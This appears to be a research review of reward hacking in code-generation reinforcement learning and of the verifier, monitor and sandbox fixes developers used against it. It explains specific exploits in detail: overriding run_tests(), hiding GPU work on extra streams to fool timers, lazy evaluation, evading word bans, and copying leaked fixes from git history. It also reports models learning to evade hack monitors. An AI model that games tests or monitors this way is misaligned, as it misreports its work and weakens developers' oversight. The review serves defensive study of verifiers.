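Zhong and colleagues' hacker-fixer loop can make verifiers reject honest solutions as well as exploits. On KernelBench, a benchmark of fast GPU programs, they checked each repair only against the reference solution. The success rate of known exploits on their evaluation task fell from 62% to 0%, but the final verifier also rejected every honest solution in their test, because the fixer had blocked a standard function that the task instructions recommend and the reference never calls. They had to relax two of the defences afterwards. On Terminal-Bench,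 where a model attempted each task honestly after every repair, the verifiers still accepted 65% of honest attempts, down from 76%, but the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%.

Human review avoids some of these mistakes but takes much more labor. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same type, with 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised it in three repair rounds and a final review. In that work, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that the last round of automated audits flagged. When the engineers rewrote an instruction, a colleague who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a fix from the new text, and the edit stayed only if that fix passed. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

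Most of this work helped correct solutions pass. Dan and colleagues found 34 tasks whose main defect was insufficient tests. They dropped 33 because the engineers did not write new tests, and added one assertion to the other. Before release, they confirmed that the reference patch passed and an empty patch failed on every remaining task. Rajan later attacked 100 of the 642 released tasks and hacked 23. One of his attacker's patches replaced a query rewriter with a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

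Test suites are hard to repair partly because the most useful tests depend on how a particular solution is wrong. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model examine each passing patch and write tests for requirements the patch might violate. They rejected a patch only if a test checked something the task asked for, passed on the reference solution and failed on the patch. They rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) across five benchmarks. The rejection rate on SWE-bench Verified was 7.6%.

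On three of the benchmarks, the researchers also wrote extra tests before looking at any submissions. These tests caught only 13.4% of the patches that the full audit had rejected. When the researchers added tests from audits of up to three submissions per task and ran them on the remaining submissions, the share rose to 72.4%, but the full audit agreed with only about half of the rejections from this larger set of tests. The results suggest that a team that strengthens its tests only once, before training, will miss many of the errors its model later makes.

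An audit's result depends at least as much on how strictly the auditor defines a wrong patch as on the method. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that shares its name with Together AI's agent, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing patches. Rajan checked passing patches from a different set of submissions and confirmed only 0.9% as wrong. He counted a patch as wrong only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed.

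### What cheap fuzzing finds

All of these audits use capable models or many hours of human work. *Fuzzing*, which runs a program on many generated inputs to find failures, needs far fewer resources. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to verifiers on an ordinary computer, using fixed templates for wrong answers. The paper's deliberately faulty code verifier ran only the visible tests and also accepted a program that printed the expected text. It accepted about 56% of the wrong programs. In a step-by-step comparison, requiring the function to return the right value cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

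Random search found an exploit within four attempts in each of 200 trials on similar verifiers of arithmetic answers and structured tool calls. This shows how quickly a reward signal can expose a crude bug, although the search drew from a fixed pool of templates that already contained exploits.

Ray planted the bugs himself in toy tasks such as reversing a string, and the templates matched those bugs. His study therefore supports fuzzing as a first check for known mistakes. It does not show how many subtle gaps fuzzing would find in a real repository's tests, or what a trained model would try.

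A related method can catch grader errors that attackers overlook. Rajan automatically corrupted correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks, for example by scaling numbers or shuffling rows. The graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong outputs, and his one-shot model attacks had not hacked any of those tasks.

### Whether a model in training would find the weakness

An audit can prove that a wrong patch passes the tests, but not that a model in training would write one. Rajan told his attackers to cheat and showed them the hidden tests, which inflates his rates as a forecast of cheating in training. But each attacker had at most three patches per task in a run and, unlike a model in training, did not learn from its successes, which biases the rates downward.

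Rajan looked for signs of the weakness in 134 public SWE-bench submissions. Their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap appears to arise because the hackable tasks are easier to pass, honestly or not. A modest difference remained (p = 0.014) when he pooled three attack runs and compared the hackable tasks with others that the attacker could pass. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on R2E-Gym solved 43% of the tasks he had first flagged and 29% of the rest, but the sample was so small that this gap could easily be chance.

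The SWE-smith trajectories are closer to training conditions, because SWE-smith kept a trajectory only if its patch passed the tests. In a sample of 873 of these trajectories, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the real fix, as mentioned earlier. A model reviewer judged about a third of those patches (6.9% of the sample) to be wrong and most of the others to be harmless. One of the wrong patches checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table. The agent trained on this data learned by imitation, so the sample shows that wrong patches reached a real training set, but not whether reinforcement learning would have made them more common.

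## Controlled training experiments with weak tests and penalties

Finding out whether reinforcement learning makes wrong programs more common requires training the same model twice and changing only the tests. Rajan's audit suggested this as the natural next experiment, and Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) reported the results.

### A leaky test suite and a stronger one

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+, a related project, supplies about 105 generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 exercises. The leaky arm used the original tests to compute the reward, and the hardened arm used the generated tests instead. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with the same five random seeds and otherwise identical settings. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and the criteria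 for judging it before collecting the data.

Zhang then used the generated tests to score both arms on 292 exercises that neither had trained on. The hardened arm finished 0.20 percentage points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to count the leak as benign if the gap was reliably below 1.5 points, and the upper bound was 0.75. This rules out a large absolute loss, but training added only about 2 points in either arm, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the benefit.

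In training, the leaky arm received 8.37 points more reward than the hardened arm. The leaky arm's five runs produced 2,821 false positives, which Zhang defines as programs that pass the original tests but fail the generated ones. About 15% of rewarded rollouts were false positives. This share, which Zhang calls the false-positive mass, was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no reliable trend.

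Zhang classified all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed 47.6% as wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as time limits, invalid inputs or generated tests that rejected correct code. The first version of the classification rules put the figure at 68.8%, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in the generated tests. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect verifiers, one much stricter than the other.

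A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which exercises would produce false positives. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the generated ones. Exercises that scored worse on this check also had more false positives in training (rank correlation 0.80). On the 77 exercises that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Zhang estimated that repairing the tests of just 18 exercises would remove about half of the false positives.

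Zhang repeated the design with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The false-positive share fell slightly in the first and stayed flat in the second. It also did not grow in new 800-step runs, with three runs per arm for each model. The DeepSeek runs were precise enough to make this result convincing, but the Llama runs would more likely than not have missed a rise of about four points.

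### Why the share stayed flat

GRPO gives every accepted program in a group the same advantage. Suppose that 40% of a model's programs for an exercise are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted, and 50% fail. If training makes both accepted kinds 1.5 times as common, they rise to 60% and 15%, but wrong programs are still one fifth of the rewarded ones. A flat share is therefore expected when accepted programs earn the same reward whether or not they are correct, and it doesn't rule out an increase in wrong but accepted programs.

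The exception is a group where every accepted program is wrong, because all the positive advantage then goes to wrong code. This happened in 11.9% of the groups that contained an accepted program. Such groups could have made false positives spread, but Zhang found no growth in them either.

According to Zhang, training selected mistakes the models already made. In 9 of the 11 persistent cases Zhang examined, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as among those accepted after training. In the largest of these cases, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. A search for signs of hacking found none, and the mistakes were ordinary ones, like forgetting duplicates in the invented second-largest-value problem.

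### Fixed weaknesses and random errors

Several earlier studies found that reinforcement learning tolerates a surprising amount of verifier error, but most of them simulated it by flipping rewards at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested a simple rule for this case on Python problems:

J = share of correct programs accepted − share of wrong programs accepted.

If J is above zero, correct programs receive higher rewards on average than incorrect ones, and the model should keep improving, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a model that reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies between models, however, and a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped.

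Suppose a verifier accepts every correct program and, at random, 15% of wrong ones. Over many attempts, a wrong program receives an average reward of 0.15, compared with 1 for a correct program. Now suppose the tests always accept one particular mistake and reject all others. The overall error rate may still be 15%, but that mistake receives a reward of 1 every time, the same as a correct program, however long training continues. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) redraws its random errors each time a problem comes up, and it acknowledges that its controlled experiments do not model such persistent errors.

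Systematic errors can do much more damage than Zhang found. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic. Training with an exact verifier raised the average score from about 0.2 to 0.9, and random errors only delayed the improvement. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers close to the right one, the score stopped rising, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began to write code-like text followed by arbitrary numbers, and its true score fell almost to zero. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less harm, because the model could add the word and still do the arithmetic.

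The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm to training. When the team narrowed the range of accepted wrong answers to one side of the correct answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse. With each of these weaknesses, a single habit earns reward on every problem. Zhang's wrong programs had no such habit in common, because each depended on a gap in the tests for one exercise.

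### HardTests and Themis

Two other projects replaced weaker tests with stronger ones and mainly measured benchmark scores. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own HardTests, using an all-or-nothing reward. They evaluated the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps of each run on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Qwen3-4B | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
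|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The difference in the first column is fewer than three problems, and in the second it is eight. He and colleagues give no confidence intervals. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on its own solutions, and the version trained on wrong solutions beat the version trained on a random mix by about a point on single attempts. This suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise. HardTests also accepts more correct programs than TACO does, so part of any benefit may come from fewer false negatives.

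In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests in a checked version of TACO, where about 40% of problems had five tests or fewer. Their system has a model write a checker for valid inputs and a program that generates ordinary, extreme and complicated cases. It then keeps about 20 tests per problem, chosen partly for catching wrong programs that other models wrote. The original tests caught 89.3% of wrong programs produced in the same way, and the best reduced set caught 94.7%.

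The table averages their scores on LiveCodeBench and the stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | Before training | Original tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

(The paper prints 56.7 in the first row, but the individual scores average 53.9.) Stronger tests raised all four models' scores by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Gains across four models are more persuasive than a single comparison, although the paper gives one score per setting and no error bars. For the two base models, reinforcement learning with the original tests had already produced most of the gain.

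Themis also shows how false positives can stall training without teaching the model a hack. On 10,000 random problems from KodCode, the average reward quickly approached 1, which left so few mixed results to learn from that the model barely changed. Ye and colleagues blame severe false positives, but easy problems would have the same effect, and DeepCoder's developers had rejected KodCode as too easy. Two runs on a filtered set of KodCode problems give a cleaner comparison, in which Themis tests raised the average score from 57.7 to 58.8.

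### A model that could overwrite its own tests

Unlike the studies above, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses an environment with an obvious way around the tests. Qwen3-4B writes solutions to medium and hard LeetCode problems, and the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check them. If the model's code defines a function with that name, its version replaces the real one, though the prompt doesn't mention this. A program gets 0.5 points for format and 3 more if the check passes.

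An earlier set of experiments with this loophole used three runs of 200 steps per setting. Before training, the model replaced the function in 0.09% of answers. In every run without a countermeasure, the model discovered the hack, usually within 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of answers to new problems passed only the model's own check, and another 14% were correct but still replaced the function. Some replacements did nothing, and others printed the results without checking them. A model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

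The experimenters then compared two uses of a monitor that flags hacks. The penalty took 3 points from each flagged rollout, while screening left flagged rollouts out of the update. With perfect labels, the final hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and both models solved more problems than the one trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly weaker because the monitor did not flag correct programs that also replaced the function, so training could still reinforce replacing it.

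Less accurate monitors gave mixed results. One was a *probe*, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The model did not learn to hack in any of the three runs with a probe penalty, but it did in one of the three with probe screening. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, screening failed in two of three runs. Across all the monitors, four screening runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one penalty run. However, penalties reduced coding ability more than screening did. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 points higher.

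The team also tried *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction encouraging the hack during training and removes that instruction afterwards. Without the instruction, some of these models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost every time.

Hacking can earn more reward than honest work even when a monitor penalizes it. Suppose the monitor makes a random mistake on 10% of rollouts. Nine hacks in ten are caught and keep only the 0.5 format points, while the tenth gets 3.5, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns an average of 0.5 + 3p, minus 0.3 for wrongful penalties. Honest work therefore earns more only if p is above 0.2, which is about the model's success rate at the start. On harder problems, where p is lower, hacking still earns more. A larger penalty would change this, but it would also take more reward from honest programs flagged by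 mistake.

Wong and colleagues extended the work to ten runs per setting and 400 steps, and simple penalties looked much worse. In most runs, the model learned to hack whether the penalty came from a probe or a judge, partly because it learned to evade the monitor. The new monitors were also built with less information about the hack. The earlier team had trained its probe on examples of test tampering, and its judge's instructions listed overwriting the evaluation function as a hack. Wong and colleagues trained their probe on other kinds of data, and their judge's instructions did not mention the loophole. When they trained a probe on examples from runs that had already hacked, the penalty worked again. A project may therefore need to catch a hack once before it can build a monitor that reliably stops it.

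Simulated monitors with random errors, even at 70% accuracy, did as well as or better than the real probe and judge. Whether errors are fixed or random therefore matters for monitors as well as for tests, because a model can only learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern.

Wong and colleagues also reduced hacking without a monitor by mixing in easier problems, which raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49%. The share of runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%, and the runs that still learned to hack started about 70 steps later. Extending the easier runs to 800 steps made little difference. These results support Lu and colleagues' argument that models come to favor shortcuts earliest where valid solutions are rare.

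### Why hacking spread in some runs

Zhang's flat result seems to conflict with reports from full training runs. The Qwen team saw honest solutions decline while the test pass rate held steady, and X-Coder's developers saw their model exploit edge cases for partial reward late in training. The controlled experiments suggest several explanations.

The most important factor is probably whether one exploit works on many tasks. A model that replaces run_tests() can collect full reward on any problem, while an honest attempt at a hard problem usually fails, so training favours the hack. Code that forgets to handle duplicates earns reward only where the tests miss that mistake, and the mistake doesn't help with the next exercise. An agent with a shell is much closer to the first case, because the same few commands can find the fix in many tasks if old repositories still contain later commits.

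The difference in difficulty suggests the same conclusion. About half of all rollouts passed in Zhang's hardened Qwen runs, so the model had plenty of correct programs to learn from, whereas one in five passed at the start of training in the LeetCode environment.

The runs also differed in size by more than their step counts suggest. Zhang's published totals imply 16 rollouts per step, or 6,400 in a 400-step run. The LeetCode runs used 256 per step, so the hack took hold only after about 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. Zhang's 800-step runs stopped at 12,800 rollouts, while a single step of Xiaomi's run has about 25,000. At the untrained Qwen3-4B's rate of 0.09%, a run of 6,400 rollouts would contain about six attempts to replace the tests. Zhang's experiments may have been too small for a rare exploit to take hold, although learning rates and the number of updates also matter.

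A larger model should produce fewer passive false positives because it makes fewer ordinary mistakes, but it may also find exploits that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never tries. Zhang limits the claims to small models, short tasks and short runs.

In repository repair, stronger tests cannot catch a copied fix, so Zhang's method would count it as a correct solution. An experiment on this exploit would have to keep the tests fixed and vary what the sandbox contains.

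## Run reports from GPU-kernel training: rules added after exploits

In the LeetCode experiments, the researchers knew about the loophole before training started. Developers who train models to write GPU programs have often found loopholes by reading what their models wrote, and several have published the exploits along with the rules they added.

A GPU *kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices. Most AI developers rarely write kernels because the PyTorch library includes fast ones for common operations. In the usual training task, the model receives a short PyTorch program and must write kernels that produce the same output in less time. It writes them in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming language, or in Triton, a simpler alternative based on Python. The projects below all train or evaluate on KernelBench, whose 250 main tasks cover single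 operations (Level 1), short sequences of operations (Level 2) and whole neural networks (Level 3).

### Speed as part of the reward

In July 2025, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, described training a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 of these tasks. The model had four turns per task in which to write a kernel, see the errors or the measured speed, and revise it. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

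0.3 + (PyTorch's time / kernel's time).

A correct kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch scores 0.8, and one that takes half as long scores 2.3. A copy of the PyTorch program scores 1.3, because it is correct and as fast as the original. Until a model can write kernels that run faster than PyTorch, it scores higher by copying the program than by writing its own kernel.

The speed term also has no upper limit, so a program that stops the clock early can earn many times more than a correct solution. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a hack can earn at most as much as a correct solution.

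### Kevin's exploits and the rules against them

In early experiments with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues often saw three hacks that each ran the PyTorch code the model was supposed to replace. The researchers responded by giving zero reward to any program that contained certain words.

| Hack | What the program did | Words that now meant zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Called PyTorch's own operation | `torch.nn`, `torch.nn.functional` |
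| Fallback | Tried a broken CUDA kernel, then called PyTorch when it failed | `try`, `except` |
| Inheritance | Defined its answer as an empty extension of the reference program, so the reference code ran | `pass`, which Python uses to fill an empty block |

Baronio and colleagues think the smaller model was too weak for the tasks, so hacks were often the only attempts that earned reward, and GRPO reinforced them strongly. They therefore switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B.

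The stronger model also hacked the reward on Level 2 tasks, where a good solution usually *fuses* several operations into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. The model fused only the operations that needed little compute and left the most demanding one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then tightened the check to give zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

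Baronio and colleagues also fixed a fault in KernelBench's correctness check. KernelBench ran the PyTorch program first and the model's kernel immediately afterwards, so the kernel's output could land in the same block of memory, which still held the right answer. A kernel that computed only the first tenth of the output could pass because the other nine tenths were already there. They reversed the order, so that the kernel runs before the answer has been computed. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's maintainers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists a more extreme version in which the kernel computes nothing.

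### Testing the banned words on two programs

A word check takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but it doesn't test what the program does when it runs.

If the check searches the whole text for the word "pass", it could give an honest kernel zero. For example, a common method for softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into probabilities, reads the data once to find the largest value and again to compute the result. A programmer might label these steps "first pass" and "second pass" in comments. A kernel could also fail for repeating the comment "Forward pass of the model," which appears in one of the project's own reference programs.

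The project's showcase kernel, which ran 1.93 times as fast as PyTorch, uses `torch.nn.Parameter` to store its weights. Read literally, the ban on `torch.nn` would reject this kernel. The task instructions allow this use, though, so the real check presumably does too.

A model could cheat on a matrix multiplication task by writing `A @ B`, which calls PyTorch's own matrix multiplication and contains none of the banned words. The program could also include a CUDA kernel that it never runs, in case the format check looks for one. It would score about 1.3 without any useful GPU programming. The other two bans are just as easy to avoid, since an `if` statement can replace `try` and a docstring can replace `pass` in an empty class. The ban on functional operators might catch some of these programs, depending on how the developers implemented it. Baronio and colleagues do not report that Kevin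 wrote any of them.

Another project, AutoTriton, gave zero reward to programs without `@triton.jit`, the marker that labels a Triton kernel. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released model and found that about 10% of its Level 1 programs were still hacks. Some satisfied the rule by defining a kernel with the marker but never called it.

Liu and colleagues replaced the word rule with a check at run time. Their environment records every Triton kernel that the program launches and marks the program as incorrect if it launches none. The check ignores comments and kernels that are never launched. But a program could still launch a trivial kernel and leave the real computation to PyTorch, much as Kevin's stronger model did. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" and treat it separately from hacking, whereas Baronio and colleagues count it as a hack. On Level 2,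 AutoTriton matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 30.6% of tasks but was at least 1.2 times as fast on only 9.2%.

### CUDA-L1's timing exploit

The exploit that raised the reward most in these reports involved the timing measurement. In *CUDA-L1* (July 2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained the large model DeepSeek-V3 on all 250 KernelBench tasks, using measured speedup as the reward.

A GPU receives work through queues called *streams*, and it can process several streams at once. KernelBench placed a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measured the time between them. The trained model wrote programs that moved their work to extra streams. The end marker did not wait for those streams, so the timing ended while the GPU was still computing. KernelBench waited for the whole GPU to finish only after placing the end marker, so the answer was ready and correct by the time it compared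 the outputs.

Suppose PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds to do a task and the model's kernel takes 8. Starting work on another stream keeps the main stream busy for 0.1 milliseconds.

| Program and clock | Measured time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel on the main stream, original clock | 8 ms | 1.25 |
| Same kernel on an extra stream, original clock | 0.1 ms | 100 |
| Same kernel on an extra stream, corrected clock | 8.1 ms | 1.23 |

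Li and colleagues found this exploit in 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%), which inflated the overall speedup to 18x. They concluded that prompt instructions were not enough and changed the measurement. In the corrected code, the main stream waits for the program's other streams before recording the end marker. The code loops over a list of those streams, so the fix works only if the grader finds them all.

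The paper's results table gives a mean speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. Its abstract still gives an average of 17.7, which is so close to the false figure that it probably dates from before the correction.

### Lazy evaluation and CUDA-L1's other defences

Users on GitHub found a second timing exploit. The program returned an object that only stored the inputs, and the calculation ran after the timer had stopped, when the correctness check compared the object with the expected output. Li and colleagues now require the output to be an ordinary PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers) with valid memory on the right device before the timing ends.

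Two further exploits reduced the work. Some programs lowered settings such as the batch size. Others saved a result under the memory address of its input and returned it when that address was used again, even if the data there had changed. The old result was sometimes within the permitted error for the new data.

Li and colleagues added three general defences during training:

- When the reward jumps, a second model checks the program for cheating.
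- A database stores known hacks, and the checking model sees the three most similar ones.
- The training code limits unusually large rewards to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

The first defence can miss a hack with an unremarkable speedup, such as a copy of the reference program. The third may do little when only one program in a group is a hack. If fifteen programs in a group of 16 have a speedup of 1.25 and one has a false speedup of 100, the false one is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the limit cuts this to 1.5. But the paper then describes GRPO's usual normalisation within the group, which would raise it to 3.9 again because the other fifteen are equal. The limit helps more when the honest programs differ in speed, because those differences still affect the normalised values. Li and colleagues chose 1.5 because they consider a speedup of 1.5 significant, although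 the limit applies to standard deviations rather than speedups.

They also remeasured any speedup above 3x on another GPU and accepted it only if the two results were within 10% of each other. This catches random measurement errors, but a timing exploit would give the same false result on both GPUs.

### Fixes during training and after release

The CUDA-L1 paper says that outside users found the lazy evaluation exploit and that the developers found the others during initial training. DeepReinforce's blog post *CUDA-L1* reports three main categories of exploit from that period and says that over 30% of generated programs attempted some form of hacking. The paper lists four categories, which is consistent with lazy evaluation having been added later.

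The timing fix is harder to date. On the *CUDA-L1* page of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user questioned how the team had measured its speedups. The developers replied that they had updated the public code, fixed a "time synchronization issue" and added comparisons with stronger PyTorch settings. The public code therefore received a timing fix only after release, even if the developers had seen the exploit during training. It is unclear from their accounts whether they retrained the model with the corrected clock or only remeasured its programs.

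### CUDA Agent's defences against earlier failures

By March 2026, developers could learn from other projects' mistakes. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI CUDA Engineer, an earlier system from Sakana AI. An outside user had reported that one of that system's kernels, claimed to be 150 times faster than the original, was three times slower.

CUDA Agent works in a shell and can take up to 150 turns per task in training, so it could try to edit the grading scripts as well as write misleading kernels. Dai and colleagues describe five defences:

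- File permissions prevent the agent from changing the scripts that check and time its code.
- A check at run time blocks calls to `torch.nn.functional`.
- The verifier compares outputs on five random inputs.
- The timing code waits for the GPU to finish, runs the kernel a few times to warm up, and averages repeated measurements.
- The agent has no web search.

The run-time block improves on Kevin's word rule because comments don't trigger it and it still works if the call is spelled differently. As described, it covers only one part of PyTorch. The written instructions also forbid other PyTorch operations, but this works only if the agent obeys them. The instructions tell the agent to run the checking scripts with `sudo`, which grants administrator rights, so the protection from file permissions fails if those rights extend to anything else.

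Five random inputs is KernelBench's standard. Li and colleagues had found five insufficient and used 1,000.

Dai and colleagues also screened their 6,000 training tasks, removing those whose output was constant or nearly the same for different inputs, since a program could solve them by returning a fixed answer. They replaced raw speedup with four reward levels: −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 for a kernel more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 for one that also beats `torch.compile`, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, by that margin. A timing hack that fakes a 100-fold speedup can still earn the maximum reward, but no more than a legitimate kernel that beats both baselines by just over 5%.

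Dai and colleagues say they made the change because raw speedup is noisy and favours easy tasks. The final model beat `torch.compile` on 96.8% of tasks, compared with 60.4% for a version trained on raw speedup. They call the environment "non-hackable" but give no hack rate and describe no attempt to break the finished defences.

### Exploits that recurred in 2026

The same tricks appeared in systems with more elaborate checks. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Nvidia's Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on a new benchmark of 235 kernel problems and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking. The agents were searching for fast programs, not training a model, so the rate is not directly comparable with CUDA-L1's.

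The largest group, 259 submissions, did the arithmetic at lower precision than the task required. Another 134 overwrote functions such as the one that reads the timer, 100 hid work on extra streams, and 67 reused results. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) also describes the stream exploit, more than a year after CUDA-L1.

One variant used a PyTorch feature that records a sequence of GPU work and replays it. The kernel ran on a stream outside the recording, so it produced the correct output once but left the recording empty. The replays did nothing, so the timer measured almost no time.

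Lin and colleagues responded to the stream exploits by banning extra streams. They accept that this also rules out some legitimate optimisations, a drawback similar to that of Kevin's word bans. They move the inputs to a new address before every timed run so that programs can't use the address to reuse earlier results. A person reviews every program that might become a new baseline, because new exploits still appear.

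Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, saw many of the older ways to avoid writing a working kernel. Some programs called PyTorch directly or never ran their kernel, while others ran a kernel that only copied PyTorch's finished result or added zero to a number. The team's first check traces which functions the program refers to and gives zero reward if none of them leads to a custom kernel. This catches a kernel that the program never refers to, but it would miss one that copies a finished result or sits behind a condition that is never true. Those cases depend on a second check by GPT-5, the same model the team was training. The team does not report how often hacking occurred before or after these checks.

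### How many rounds the open projects document

The reports document several fixes but few searches for new exploits afterwards.

| Project | Documented cycles of exploit and fix | Evidence after the last fix |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin | Two | Benchmark scores, with no count of hacks |
| CUDA-L1 | At least two, including one after release | New speed measurements, with no count of hacks |
| Dr. Kernel | One | Training with and without the check, compared on speed |
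| CUDA Agent | None in its own training | Benchmark scores, with no count of hacks |

Kevin's first cycle comes closest to a full round, because the developers kept looking for hacks after they switched models and found the partial fusion. But the switch was their main response, and they don't say exactly when they added each word rule. For CUDA-L1, outside users did part of the retesting and found lazy evaluation, even though the developers had already searched for hacks and built a model to detect them.

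## Run reports from repository repair: removing leaked fixes

Most of the GPU-kernel exploits produced programs that did less work than they appeared to. In repository repair, a model can instead earn full reward by copying the developers' fix. Tests can't detect this, so builders have to remove the fix from the environment or detect when the model looks it up.

### How a reset repository keeps the later fix

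Git, the system that tracks changes in most code projects, saves each state of a project as a commit that records which commit came before it. Branches and tags are names that point to commits. A branch moves to newer commits as work continues, while a tag usually marks a release and stays on the same commit. Downloading a repository normally copies every commit that can be reached by following the history back from any branch or tag.

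Suppose a project has five commits. Commit 2 is the base commit, commit 3 contains the fix, the developers tagged commit 4 as a release, and commit 5 is the latest. Resetting the copy to commit 2 restores the old files and moves the current branch back, but it doesn't delete the three later commits. The release tag still points to commit 4, whose history includes the fix in commit 3.

Deleting the tag doesn't solve the problem either, because git's local log of where each branch has pointed still lists commit 5. Even without the log, the commits stay in git's storage until a clean-up deletes everything that no name or log entry leads to. In the table, each row includes the steps above it.

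| Cleaning step | Where the fix remains |
|---|---|
| Reset to the base commit | Saved copies of the original branches, later tags, the log, raw storage |
| Remove the link to the original repository | Later tags, the log, raw storage |
| Delete later tags | The log, raw storage |
| Clear the log | Raw storage |
| Delete commits that nothing leads to | Nowhere in git |

SWE-bench's original set-up scripts performed only the steps in the first two rows of the table. Epoch AI, a research organisation, published one of these scripts in July 2025, when it rebuilt the benchmark's containers to make them smaller. The script copied the whole Django repository, reset it to the base commit and removed the link to the original repository. The Git history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes specific to that task.

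Epoch AI saved much of this space by letting many Django tasks share one copy of the commit history. Together with other changes, this cut the containers for the full benchmark from 684 to 67 gibibytes. A history that ends at each task's base commit is much harder to share, so removing the leaked fixes uses up some of the space saved.

Epoch AI left the full history in place because it wanted its containers to match the originals, but warned that a model might reach later code through tags or leftover commits. It thought this was unlikely with the models of the time but could become a problem with future ones.

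### The SWE-bench leak

The problem became public about two months later, in September 2025, when a report on SWE-bench's GitHub page showed agents finding the later fix in the repository's history and copying it. In one run, a model working on version 5.2.4 of the testing tool pytest noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

SWE-bench's maintainers said they had already written code to hide later history and had thought it was enough. They changed the containers so that the relevant commits were no longer available. They also started work on a website for browsing and searching agents' runs, because people previously had to download the records.

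The maintainers said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but at the time they had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check older rollouts. They had read many rollouts before without noticing the loophole, and thought that only recent models used it, perhaps because of reward hacking in their training.

A rare exploit matters more in training than in a benchmark. If an agent copies the fix in 1% of benchmark runs, its score rises by at most one percentage point. If it does so in 1% of training rollouts, those rollouts can receive large advantages on hard tasks, so the model may copy more often after each update.

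### MiMo-V2-Flash's count of attempts

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same leak during training. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, an open-weight model, in December 2025 and published the report in January 2026. The team trained its coding agent on about 120,000 environments, many built automatically from real repositories. The agent had a shell, a file editor and minimal instructions that prescribed no way of working. This was meant to let it discover good practices during training, but it also left the agent free to discover shortcuts.

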